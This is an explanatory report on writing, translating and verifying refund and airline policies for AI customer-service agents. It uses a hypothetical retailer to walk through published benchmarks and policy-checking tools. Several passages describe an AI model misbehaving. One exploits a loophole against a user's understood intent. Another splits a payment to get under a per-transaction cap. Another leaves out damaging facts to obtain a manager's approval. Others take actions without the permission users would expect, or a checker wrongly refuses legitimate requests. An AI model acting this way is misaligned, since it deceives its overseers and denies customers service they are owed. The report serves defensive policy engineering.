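Two of the 17 loopholes were in the retail policy, and neither affected any task. The agent may call the exchange tool only "once per order", but it's unclear whether a failed attempt counts. The policy also doesn't cover whether a customer can later return an order that the agent has modified.

The shop's software settled both questions before an agent could exploit them. Modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject further changes. Cao counted 32 policy checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. Four retail statuses block further action on an order, compared with one in the airline system. According to the airline policy, the software does not check whether a passenger qualifies for cancellation or compensation, so the agent is the only safeguard.

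The airline policy is also more complicated. It has 24 conditional clauses, compared with 13 in the retail policy, and its cancellation and compensation rules each list several ways to qualify. Cao suspects that complexity and loose enforcement are linked, because complicated rules are harder to build into tools. But there are only two domains, and the one with the more complicated policy is also the more loosely enforced, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributes. Separating them would take an experiment that adds checks to the airline tools, or removes checks from the retail tools, while leaving the policy unchanged.

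If the refund agent's tool marks each item as refunded and rejects a second request, it no longer matters whether the policy is vague about double refunds. But a tool can also enforce the wrong rule. According to Cao's catalogue, the retail exchange tool counts attempted exchanges, so a customer could lose an exchange because the agent mistyped an item number. The benchmark had no task that tested this.

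### Rules that are clear and wrong

Cao excluded cases in which the benchmark's expected answer contradicts the policy under any reading, treating them as errors in the answer key. Choi and colleagues instead used such contradictions to model a company whose written policy no longer matches what it wants. They took tasks that four leading models consistently failed, selected those where the policy text seemed to be the cause, and treated the expected answer as the company's real intention.

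The policy errors follow three patterns. In the first, a list looks complete but is meant as a set of examples. The airline's insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons", but the airline also wants to accept other unforeseen circumstances. In the second, a prohibition lacks an exception. The shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer with a broken chair can't get an identical replacement. In the third, the policy states a false condition, as in the case of the certificate for delayed passengers.

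For each affected task, they wrote a simpler variant, a harder variant and one with a different customer, which gave 21 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks. They then tested two models that had only the written policy as guidance.

| Share of successful runs | Original tasks | Tasks with a policy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 1% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 30% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 31% |
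| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because the new tasks were developed from ones that models had failed. Comparing Gemini's results with and without policy clarifications gives stronger evidence. When Gemini received a human-written clarification of each faulty clause, its success rate on the airline gap tasks rose from 1% to 90%, while its score on the original tasks barely changed. The model was already capable of the work but had failed because of the policy's wording.

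PolicyBank is a memory in which a second model records corrections from a developer who tests the agent before launch. It brought the same score to 74%. Two older memory systems, which learn by reusing successful runs, stayed at 1% and 2% because they treat the written policy as correct. PolicyBank also applied one correction too broadly. After learning that the insurance covers more than health and weather, it let a passenger cancel by choice, which the airline didn't want, and it needed another correction to learn where coverage ends.

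These retail results are consistent with Cao's. The retail tools could resolve vague questions about order status, but a status check can't reveal an unwritten exception for broken chairs.

### A real return policy

Benchmark policies are short and written for testing. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) instead used Amazon's public return policy (some of the team work at Amazon). GPT-4.1 searched the policy for ambiguities, and two people checked the results. For example, the policy requires most products to be returned in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define "unused". Another clause requires attached tags, intact seals and the original packaging, but doesn't specify whether a missing tag cancels the refund or only reduces it.

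The team built 40 return requests from these ambiguities and paired each with ten simulated customers, for 400 scenarios. Four models each handled every scenario, producing 1,600 conversations. Each conversation could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal or a transfer to a person.

All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Each model's decisions also varied between runs of the same scenario. Borkakoty and colleagues ran 98 scenarios three times per model and compared the runs in pairs. GPT-4.1 made the same decision in 69.5% of the pairs, GPT-5 in 34.2% and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 28.6%. A language model also played the simulated customers, which accounts for some of this variation.

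The 4.2% applies to cases where the policy is least clear, which are probably the ones customers argue about, and not to ordinary returns. The team chose 35 of the 40 requests partly because a model had already given differing answers to them in a trial. People found the requests difficult too. When annotators listed every plausible outcome for ten of them, they named about four per request and disagreed on at least one outcome in nine of the ten.

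When the policy doesn't settle a case, other factors, such as the agent's personality, can influence the decision. Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents different personalities, from "direct" to "very helpful", and the direct ones refused refunds significantly more often with all four models. So if the retailer's marketing department asked for a warmer tone, the agent could pay a different number of refunds even if the refund policy stayed the same. Anxious and outgoing customers also did slightly better than agreeable ones, though the correlations were tiny (0.11 at most).

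The team then reran 80 scenarios with the ambiguous clauses clarified, and again with fixed rules that dictated the resolution. A language model graded the conversations on a five-point scale. Clarification raised the score for following the policy by 0.26 points. The fixed rules did worse than the clarified text on average, which Borkakoty and colleagues attribute to rules forcing outcomes that conflicted with the model's own reasoning about the case. A retailer that finds an ambiguity may therefore get better decisions by explaining what it wants than by adding another rigid rule, at least where the decision requires judgement and not just checking a dollar limit.

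### Forrester's five tests

Some rules are clear and sensible for each action but fail when several actions add up. In August 2026, the research firm Forrester published five tests for such failures in *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* The tests are thought experiments, with no data on how often the failures occur.

If a company caps each transaction at $1,000, an agent asked to pay $5,000 can make five transfers of $1,000. Every transfer passes the check, and the full sum goes out. Two $120 refunds for a $240 coffee machine would follow the same pattern. A customer who returns three $150 items, however, hasn't split anything. The engine can't distinguish split refunds from separate returns, but it doesn't need to, because the managers wanted to see both.

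Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the vendor runctrl.ai, point out in *Compositional Policy Violations* that a more accurate check on each transfer wouldn't help, because no single transfer reveals the total. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it buys $90 of supplies three times in one day, exceeding the daily limit. The company had written down that limit, but its controls tested only single purchases. In Forrester's example, the company never wrote down a limit on the total. A reviewer has to look for both mistakes, and the second is harder to find because the policy has no sentence to compare with the code.

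Kurady and colleagues also describe a check that comes too early. An insurer's policy is to refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check and the customer gets an automatic quote. The refund agent would have this problem if the retailer checked the amount when the customer first asked and the agent added return postage afterwards.

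In Forrester's second test, an agent with permission to open individual customer records opens 200 of them and compiles a database that no employee would have permission to export. The refund agent's access to orders carries the same risk, because each lookup is permitted individually. In the third test, five agents each obey a limit of one message per customer per day, and the customer gets five messages. Similarly, if the retailer's chat and telephone agents each had their own $200 limit per order, a customer could collect $400 on one order by using both.

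These three failures are problems of counting. Once someone specifies which total to limit and across which agents, an engine or database that records earlier actions can enforce the limit. Forrester calls all five cases unsolved, but it also describes a product that allows only one payment per invoice number. That rule would stop the five transfers without information about the agent's plan.

The other two tests are harder to reduce to arithmetic. In the fourth, an agent needs a manager's approval for a supplier. It reports the low price, fast delivery and existing relationship but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit, and the manager approves. The refund agent could similarly report a broken coffee machine without mentioning that the same customer has reported three broken machines this year. The written rule requires approval, and the agent obtained it. The managers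 meant *informed* approval, but nobody wrote down what the manager has to see.

In the fifth test, a user asks for the cheapest suitable hosting provider. The agent learns that some migrations are slower than others, gives more and more weight to speed and recommends a provider that costs 40% more. Every step is within its permissions. A refund agent told to resolve complaints fairly might drift in the same way towards giving refunds because they are often the fastest way to close a conversation. A limit on single refunds would not reveal this, so the retailer would have to compare the agent's decisions over several weeks with what its own staff would have done.

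### Rules that are too strict

The errors in all three of PolicyBank's examples are on the side of refusal. The insured passenger, the customer with the broken chair and the delayed traveller each get less than the company wanted to give. Such errors also do harm, though a security team may regard them as safe.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off with a policy engine that gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and refuses those above a threshold. The paper tests the engine on artificial requests, including 1,093 attacks and 555 requests that it should allow.

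| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

The strictest setting stops nearly every attack but also refuses nearly all legitimate requests. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stops 92 more attacks and refuses 77 more legitimate requests. The tradeoff would be much worse for a shop, because attacks made up about two-thirds of the requests in this comparison and a shop receives a much smaller share. If the retailer had 10,000 honest refund requests and ten attacks in a month, the same change would stop about one more attack and turn away almost 1,400 more customers. This estimate uses rates from randomly generated requests, which wouldn't carry over exactly, but any retailer with mostly honest customers faces the same problem.

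Ali and colleagues also tried two simple rules on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents under attack. One rule allowed messages and payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who were in the company directory. The other allowed certain risky actions, such as deletions, only if the user had asked for them in words that the rule recognised. Together, the rules blocked 88.9% of the attacks that the test could judge and did not disrupt 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. In five of the six tasks they broke, the user wanted to invite a new person whose address was on a web page. In the sixth, a bank customer asked to change a scheduled payment in words that the rule didn't recognise.

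A model that checks other models' actions can also apply a policy too literally. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that used a list of requirements derived from an airline policy. The policy required the customer's explicit agreement, and the checker blocked a valid action because the customer hadn't used a specific word. In another case, it treated descriptive details about insurance as a script that the agent had to recite. Without the checker, the same agent had completed both tasks in all four attempts.

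Overly strict rules also tempt people to loosen them, much as some users in the file-incident reports switched on automatic approval to escape constant prompts. None of the studies here measured how often companies weaken a written policy for the same reason, but the pressure is easy to imagine. If the refund agent rejects every return without its original box, the returns department will get complaints every day, and the quickest fix is to delete the condition. Then nothing protects the retailer in the few cases where the box matters, such as sealed cosmetics. Even a narrow exception can be risky. Ali and colleagues considered accepting addresses that the agent finds on web pages, which would have fixed five of their six broken tasks. They warn that an attacker could exploit this to get their own address onto the approved list.

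Complaints also make it easier to notice where a policy is too strict than where it is too lenient. A customer who can't replace a broken chair will write in, while one who received $450 without a manager's approval has no reason to. A company that corrects its policy only after complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient over time.

### Will more capable models work out what was meant?

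One could argue that this problem will fade as models improve. A sensible employee would realise that the $200 limit is meant for the whole order, and a sufficiently capable model should interpret it the same way. Results on PolicyBank's airline tasks give this some support. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the answer the company wanted in 30% of runs, even though the policy's wording implied a different answer.

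*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on the related question of when an agent should act and when it should ask first. Its 156 scenarios involve everyday requests, such as cleaning up a downloads folder, where moving a file to the trash is probably fine but deleting it permanently may not be. Three students with AI experience labelled each scenario. When the rules were explicit, the three models tested this way chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time. When the models had to infer what the user would allow, they acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted.

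More powerful models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol acted too freely in 55% of the relevant cases, compared with 42% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of any model, at 20%. Every model asked less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Models released since then may infer intentions better, but the annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so many of these requests may have no settled intention to infer.

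A model can also understand an intention and not follow it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asks for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that the user wanted more than one, yet in 318 of 480 trials it handed over exactly one. The models in the study are now old, and several didn't do this. But the refund agent can face a similar conflict if it is told both to keep costs down and to treat customers generously.

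In other cases, the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that the user requested and that look appropriate to the model, but that break company policy because of information the model doesn't have. Suppose the retailer's fraud team has put a hold on a customer's account and recorded it in a system that the refund agent can't read. The agent would pay the refund, and so would an agent with a more capable model.

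Even a model with perfect judgement could compensate only for rules that are too lenient. It could hold back where the engine would have let it proceed, so the managers would see the second $150 refund. But when a rule is too strict, the engine blocks the right action whatever the model has understood, and the customer with the broken chair still gets no replacement. The retailer would also be relying on judgement that isn't in the policy the security team approved and that could change with the next model update.

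## How can policy errors be found before launch?

A retailer's managers write a refund rule in prose, and then a programmer or a language model turns it into code for the policy engine. The prose can be unclear or wrong, and the code can differ from it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the ideal as prose and code that agree on every decision in every situation. Nobody can check this directly, because the prose is ambiguous. But the retailer can work out an agreed, precise version of the prose by hand and use software to compare the code with that version.

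### Reading the policy clause by clause

Cao found the loopholes in the benchmark policies by asking four questions about each clause. Does it cover the situation at all (scope)? Does it settle the edge cases (boundary)? Is the result clear when another clause also applies (combination)? Does it depend on something unwritten (assumption)?

Here is how the retailer's managers might answer them for the sentence "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval":

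| Question | Applied to the refund rule | The managers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the rule cover store credit? | Yes, store credit counts like money |
| Boundary | What happens at exactly $200? | The agent may pay |
| Combination | Can a manager approve a refund after the return period? | No |
| Assumption | Does an order have only one refund? | No, and the limit is for the whole order |

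Through the last question, the managers find the mistake that allowed $450 in refunds on one order. They can now rewrite the policy: "The refund agent may pay refunds, in money or store credit, as long as the total refunded on the order stays at or below $200. A refund that would take the total higher waits for a manager. The agent pays nothing after the 90-day return period." They leave open whether to extend the period for Christmas presents, to 120 days at most.

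The questions are easy to ask once someone has thought of the situations. Cao used AI to suggest possible ambiguities, classified them by hand, and concedes that judging which readings are reasonable is subjective. At the retailer, returns desk staff would probably think of better situations than security staff, because they have seen the unusual cases. It would also help to have two of them answer the questions separately. If they disagree about the $200 order, the clause needs another sentence to clarify it.

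Some wording causes errors even when the managers agree on what they want. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions like "reasonable" amounts, rules that don't name who may act, and phrases of the form "A or B and C". If a retailer wrote "allow refunds for gold customers or orders under $200 and within 90 days", gold customers might be able to get refunds on orders of any price or age, because the 90-day limit can be read as applying only to orders under $200.

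### How often models get the translation wrong

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, tested translation on 200 written requirements, each with a known correct Cedar policy. A translation counted as a match only if it ran without errors and allowed exactly the same requests as the correct policy. The model GPT-6-Luna matched in 132 cases (66%) when it wrote the code directly, and in 178 (89%) when it worked inside AutoCedar, a system that checks the code against an agreed target. Real policies may be harder to translate, because a language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most company documents.

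The second test used real requirements for a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system. The model also had to design the schema, which lists the actions and fields that the rules can mention. Vatsa and colleagues then tested the resulting schemas and policies on 316 requests with known answers. The schema from direct translation could express 253 of them, and its policy decided only 109 of those correctly. AutoCedar's schema could express 270, and its policy decided 268 of those correctly.

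Most of that difference comes from the medical records. Direct translation got only 51 of 189 requests right there, because its categories were so broad that they lost distinctions the rules depended on. On the other two systems, it got 58 of 64 right. The overall figure of 43% is therefore a poor guide to how direct translation would do on a retailer's refund policy, though it shows how badly the method can do on a single document.

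*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that breaks each sentence into parts, such as who may act, on what and under which condition. The system checks these parts against the organisation's vocabulary, then writes the code in Rego. On 372 access rules, it produced fully correct code for 50.3%, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. But the single prompt returned code for only 77 of the rules. On those 77, the gap was much smaller, with 90.9% correct for the system and 74.0% for the single prompt.

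They also describe four errors that a compiler can't detect. The model may turn a ban into code that contains no active prohibition, drop a condition, replace a particular person with everyone in the same role, or leave out the default refusal. For example, "the agent may read the current customer's orders" could become "the agent may read orders". The code would run without errors and let the agent read every order in the database. In the 77 shared cases, the single prompt mishandled five of eight bans and dropped three of five conditions about ownership. These samples are small, but bans and ownership conditions are the rules that matter most to a security team.

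"Fully correct" in this study means that the code compiled, met a style checker's rules and passed tests that the system itself had generated. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) applied the same criteria to an earlier version of the system on a similar set of rules. There, 95.3% of the policies compiled. Of those, 98.9% passed the tests for requests they should refuse and 82.2% passed the tests for requests they should allow. The 98.9% means little by itself, since a policy that refused everything would score 100%. The tests also came from the model's own breakdown of the sentence. If that breakdown changes "per order" to "per refund", the code and the tests contain the same mistake, and the tests pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests separately for this reason.

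Code already in use is also an unreliable standard. *Reparo* (2026) examined 228 public software repositories with access policies in three languages, and between 40.6% and 55.7% of the existing policies failed validation. Some of these were presumably drafts or examples. Reparo's model-written policies were valid in 99% to 100% of cases, but valid code can still produce wrong decisions. In its tests of actual decisions, agreement was 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and lower for Rego.

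An easy way to catch a bad translation is to translate it back. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) have a model describe each coded rule in plain English without seeing the original sentence, then compare the two. They also require every rule to cite a numbered sentence in the policy, and every sentence to have at least one rule. For the retailer's original code, the description might be "the agent may pay any single refund of up to $200". A manager who meant $200 per order would probably notice the word "single", but a model comparing the description with the managers' first sentence might miss the error because the two are compatible.

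### Comparing sets of requests

Automated reasoning can check a policy against every possible request, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. It treats a policy as the set of requests it allows. To compare two policies, software translates them into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a request that policy A allows and policy B doesn't, and either finds one, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

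AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents free tools that translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and check them. AWS has proved mathematically that the translation is correct, so a passed check holds for every possible request, and a failed check means that a real counterexample exists.

To use a solver on a new policy, the retailer needs something to compare it with. AutoCedar uses two limits. The *floor* is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and the *ceiling* is the largest set that it may allow. If $F$ is the floor, $P$ the policy and $C$ the ceiling, the requirement is

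$$F \subseteq P \subseteq C.$$

Let $a$ be the refund requested, $r$ the sum already refunded on the order (both in dollars), and $d$ the days since the purchase. For refunds without a manager, the rewritten policy gives these limits:

- Floor: $r \ge 0$, $a + r \le 200$ and $d \le 90$.
- Ceiling: $a + r \le 200$ and $d \le 120$.

The managers have not decided whether to allow refunds for Christmas presents between 90 and 120 days. Until they do, the code may allow or refuse these refunds.

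The retailer's old code allows a refund if $a \le 200$ and $d \le 90$. It passes the floor check, because if the refunds on an order total at most $200, each one is also at most $200. For the ceiling, the solver looks for a refund that the code allows and the ceiling doesn't. It could return $a = 150$, $r = 150$ and $d = 10$, a second $150 refund on the same order, so the code has to become stricter.

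If the programmer changes the condition to $a + r < 200$, the ceiling check now passes, but the floor check fails at $a = 200$ and $r = 0$ because the managers wanted to allow a refund of exactly $200. With $a + r \le 200$, both checks pass. The floor needs the condition $r \ge 0$ because the solver would otherwise allow negative past refunds. The floor would then include a $250 refund on an order with minus $50 in past refunds. The old code refuses that refund, so the solver would have reported the code as too strict as well as too lenient.

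### How AutoCedar builds the target

Writing floors and ceilings by hand would be hard for most managers, so AutoCedar builds them from smaller pieces. It splits the policy document into sentences, and a model drafts a short piece of Cedar for each requirement and maps each sentence to the actions it affects. A person or another model reviews each piece alongside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. If the document lists some permitted cases without stating whether the list is complete, AutoCedar requests clarification. It then computes the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces and locks them before a model writes the policy.

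The system may also detect that the schema can't express a requirement. This would happen with the retailer's rule, because a refund request contains an amount but not the sum already refunded on the order. The retailer would have to add a field for that sum and fill it from the order database, not from the model's input.

When a check fails, AutoCedar gives the model the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. The model can't change the target. On 100 tasks with ready-made targets, the model passed 84 given the target and one attempt, 94 when it could retry with the solver's raw output, and all 100 with AutoCedar's fuller feedback. Writing code to fit a clear target is therefore close to solved, at least for tasks like these.

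### What the proof leaves open

A proof of this kind shows that the code matches the reviewed target, but not that the target is what the organisation wants. If the managers had approved a target of $200 per refund, the solver would have proved the old code correct, and the three $150 refunds would have gone out.

In the 200-case test, AutoCedar completed 197 policies, and every one satisfied its target. But 19 of them differed from the correct policy, and in all 19 the target itself was wrong. In 17 of these, the floor included requests that the correct policy refuses, so the finished code had to allow them. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so nobody knows whether a manager would have caught more of these errors than a model did.

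The guarantee also covers only actions that the document mentions. If the refund policy doesn't mention cancelling orders, AutoCedar creates no floor or ceiling for cancellations and would not detect a stray rule that permits them. The proof also applies to the Cedar language, not to the program that implements it and makes the decisions. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) notes that Cedar's developers test this program by running it and a formal model of the language on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This testing is good evidence that the program is correct, but it isn't a proof.

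### Checks that need no target

AWS runs simpler checks when a customer writes a rule in plain English. A model translates the rule into Cedar, and software confirms that it refers only to tools and inputs that exist. The solver then looks for signs of a mistake. In AWS's example, a refund rule applies to customers whose tier is gold *and* platinum. No customer has both tiers, so the rule can never allow anything, and the author clearly meant "or". Another rule permits bulk discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

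These checks take the retailer almost no effort, but they can't detect a plausible rule with the wrong content. Suppose the programmer writes that a refund may go out if the amount is at most $200 *or* the purchase was within 90 days. The rule would allow a $5,000 refund for a television in the first 90 days. It would still pass the checks because it allows some refunds and blocks others. Comparing the rule with the ceiling would reveal the error.

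*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) combines similar checks with a second model that judges whether the code matches the prose. The judge can catch a wrong limit because it reads the original sentence. But it can misread that sentence in the same way as the translator, particularly when both models come from the same company, as they did here.

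| System | What it checks the code against | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The available tools, and signs of a logical mistake | A plausible rule with the wrong limit |
| Prose2Policy and structured decomposition | Tests that the system generates from its own breakdown of the sentence | A misreading in that breakdown |
| Mondl and colleagues | Signs of a logical mistake, and a second model's judgement | A misreading that both models share |
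| AutoCedar | A floor and a ceiling built from approved pieces | A wrong piece that the reviewer approved |

A retailer with only a few rules doesn't need all of this. It could write the floor and ceiling for the refund limit in an afternoon and run AWS's free comparison tool on them. AutoCedar's method makes more sense for an 80-clause policy, where nobody can keep all the combinations in mind.

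### Testing the rules

Tests are still useful after a proof, partly because managers can read them. The clause review already supplies the first few. These are cases for refunds without a manager's approval:

| Refund requested | Already refunded on the order | Days since purchase | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | 10 | Pay |
| $201 | $0 | 10 | Ask a manager |
| $150 | $150 | 10 | Ask a manager |
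| $60 | $0 | 90 | Pay |
| $60 | $0 | 121 | Refuse |

The managers should fill in the last column before anyone runs the code, because if they see the program's answer first, they will be tempted to accept it as reasonable.

A common measure of such tests is rule coverage, the share of the policy's code that they execute. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes a test command for Rego that can report it. The command can also fail a test run if coverage is below a chosen percentage, but that threshold is zero by default, according to ManKier's copy of the *opa-test* manual page. Low coverage means that some rules are untested. Even with high coverage, tests can miss errors. For example, two tests, at $100 and $240, would fully cover the original $200 comparison without trying a second refund on the same order.

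Mutation testing asks whether the tests would notice a mistake. Someone deliberately alters the policy, runs the tests again and expects at least one to fail. The five cases above do fairly well at this:

- Replacing "at most $200" with "less than $200" makes the first case fail.
- Raising the limit to $2,000 makes the second fail.
- Ignoring earlier refunds makes the third fail.
- Shortening the return period to nine days makes the fourth fail.
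- Deleting the time limit makes the fifth fail.

But if someone adds a rule that lets the agent cancel orders, all five tests still pass.

*Text2NGAC* (2026) had the same problem. The system turns written policies into a graph of permissions. The experiment used eight kinds of alteration, with 30 altered versions of each for every dataset. In the first run, the main behavioural checks couldn't detect added permissions, because each test came from a sentence in the policy and no sentence described those permissions. The team then patched the checks. The experiment takes about 18 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor and makes no calls to a language model, so the retailer could run something similar after every change. Its tests should also cover actions that the policy never mentions, all with the expected result "refuse".

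If the same rule runs in several places, such as the gateway and the harness, the retailer should run the test cases through each one. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* found no earlier work that reported whether different enforcement points produce the same decisions.

### Replaying past cases

The retailer can run the new rules on thousands of old refund requests that its staff decided, and review every case where the code's result differs from the staff's decision. Some differences will come from errors in the code, and others from staff mistakes or exceptions that nobody wrote down.

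A translated policy that agrees with every recorded decision may still work poorly on new tasks. Palumbo and colleagues produced ten translations of the τ²-bench airline policy and revised each one until it agreed with a model's verdict on every recorded decision. They then used each translation to control an agent on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. The agent's success rate ranged from 53% to 100% across the translations, while with a handwritten policy it succeeded every time.

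In the five translations analysed in detail, seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the policy wrongly blocked. The main error was requiring a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only if the customer relies on insurance. The recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations, all of which should have been refused, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the record just as well.

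The retailer's records may have the opposite flaw. A payment system records the refunds staff paid, but possibly not the requests they refused by phone. Code that paid every request would then match the records perfectly. So before the replay, someone should count how many cases each rule should allow and how many it should refuse. If either number is close to zero, the retailer has to invent more cases of that kind.

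A high number of blocked actions can mislead too. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical agent against Cedar rules that a model had generated, mostly from a policy of 88 rules, of which earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23. The generated rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs that complied with the hand-coded ones. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the generated rules covering more of the policy, which is probably part of the explanation. But the generated rules would also have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record, one fewer than a ban on all changes would have blocked. The study measured coverage and not whether the agent could still do its job, so its results can't be used to distinguish a thorough policy from an unusable one. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Sondera, warn that overly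 restrictive rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

### Log-only trials

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings for trying out rules. One puts the whole engine in log-only mode, so no rule can block anything. The other puts a single rule in that mode while the rest stay in force.

Running a new agent in production with the whole policy engine in log-only mode is dangerous, because the refund agent could pay any amount to anyone while the retailer collected evidence. It would be safer to connect the agent to a dummy payment system, or to have staff make the payments it proposes. Once the basic limits are in force, the retailer can test additional rules one at a time on real traffic.

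For each trial rule, AWS counts how often the rule matched a request and how often it would have changed the decision, which AWS calls a decision flip. Suppose the retailer is considering a ban on refunds after 60 days. If the rule matched 400 requests in a month and would have flipped 30 of them, staff can read those 30 conversations and decide whether the customers deserved refunds. According to AWS, if the number of flips stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic.

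A zero has several possible explanations, however. Perhaps no customer made the kind of request the rule covers, or the engine evaluated the rule only partly, which AWS reports as a separate count. A rule that is too lenient can also produce a zero. The original $200 limit would have produced no flips on the three $150 refunds, because it allowed them all.

AWS also evaluates each trial rule separately from other trial rules. If the retailer tries a permit for refunds up to $500 together with a ban on refunds to suspicious accounts, the log will count refunds that the permit would newly allow, even if the ban would have blocked them. A log-only trial never shows how the agent reacts to a refusal, for example whether it splits a $240 refund into two of $120.

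### Changing the rules after approval

AWS lets security, compliance and operations teams set rules without changing the agent's code. Reviewing that code won't reveal rule changes, so these changes need a separate review.

Because a policy goes from intention to code in two steps, it makes sense to have two approvals. Someone from the returns department confirms that the sentence is what the company wants, and someone who can read Cedar confirms that the code matches it. Neither approver should be the person who proposed the change. Keeping the prose, code and tests in one version-controlled repository makes it harder to update one and forget the others. Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, automatically runs a style checker and tests on its Rego policies.

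The most useful thing to attach to a proposed policy change is a comparison of the old and new rules. A solver can determine whether the new rules allow the same requests as before, more, fewer, or some new ones while refusing others that were previously allowed. People often get this wrong when they read the rules themselves. In one of AWS's examples, a discount doesn't apply to limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion covers only orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter but allows more, such as a discount on 73 limited-edition items. In another example, a developer splits a photo-sharing rule into three shorter ones to make it easier to read, and owners lose access to their own private photos.

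AWS can also check each new or changed rule together with all the existing ones. *Policy create and update* describes a strict setting that rejects a rule if the analysis finds any problem. Another setting ignores all findings, and AWS uses it in its example of creating a log-only rule. A retailer that copies the example should change that setting before it enforces the rule.

The managers shouldn't have to approve the whole policy again after each small correction, or they will stop reading it. AutoCedar records which sentence each piece of code came from. When a reviewer objects to a sentence, the system withdraws approval only for the pieces that depend on it, then checks the new policy against the complete target. The retailer can do the same by hand if every rule has a comment giving its sentence number. Each error found before or after launch should also become a permanent test case,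 so that a later edit can't bring it back unnoticed.

Change control has to cover a rule's enforcement mode as well as its text. On AWS, a single command switches a rule from enforcement back to log-only mode without changing its name, identifier or wording. This is helpful in an emergency, such as when a new rule starts refusing every refund. But a comparison of the rule's text would show no difference, and AWS's list of policies can still show the rule as "ACTIVE", because the enforcement mode is in a different field. Someone who looked only at the status would think the $200 limit was still in force.

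## Which risks are measured, and how many test runs are enough?

Correct rules limit what the refund agent can do, but they don't show how well it works within those limits. The agent could follow every rule and still turn away customers owed a refund or send half of all requests to a manager. The retailer has to measure this behaviour in tests, and the reviewer has to judge how much a good test result proves.

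### Metric coverage

The retailer can begin with a list of risks. For each one, it writes down what it will measure, the worst result it would accept and who has to act if the result is worse. Here is an invented version for the refund agent:

| Risk | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request goes unresolved | Task success | At least 90% | Head of returns |
| The agent breaks the refund policy | Policy violations | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations | Head of returns |
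| A customer owed a refund doesn't get it | Wrongful denials | None | Head of returns |
| The agent obeys an instruction planted in a message | Success of injected instructions | At most 1% | Security lead |
| Staff get too many cases, or too few | Escalation rate | 5% to 15% | Head of returns |
| Staff disagree with the agent's decisions | Reversals by staff | At most 2% | None |
| A stranger receives a customer's address | None | None | Security lead |
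| Refunds add up to too much | Total paid per day | $5,000 | Finance director |

Five of the eight risks have a measure, a threshold and an owner, so metric coverage is 63%. The gaps are more useful to a reviewer than the percentage. The retailer hasn't decided how many wrongful denials are too many, hasn't made anyone responsible for acting if staff keep reversing the agent's decisions, and doesn't measure leaked addresses.

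The percentage is also easy to inflate. If the retailer deleted the row about addresses, metric coverage would rise to 71% without making the agent safer. A reviewer should therefore compare the retailer's list with someone else's, such as OWASP's ten categories, and with failures in actual conversations. Sanjeed's *Responsible AI Playbook for Agentic AI* lists dozens of possible measures but advises teams to read a sample of real runs first and choose measures for the failures they find. Sanjeed works for HoneyHive, which sells software for this kind of monitoring, but reading the runs requires no particular product.

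### What each measure counts

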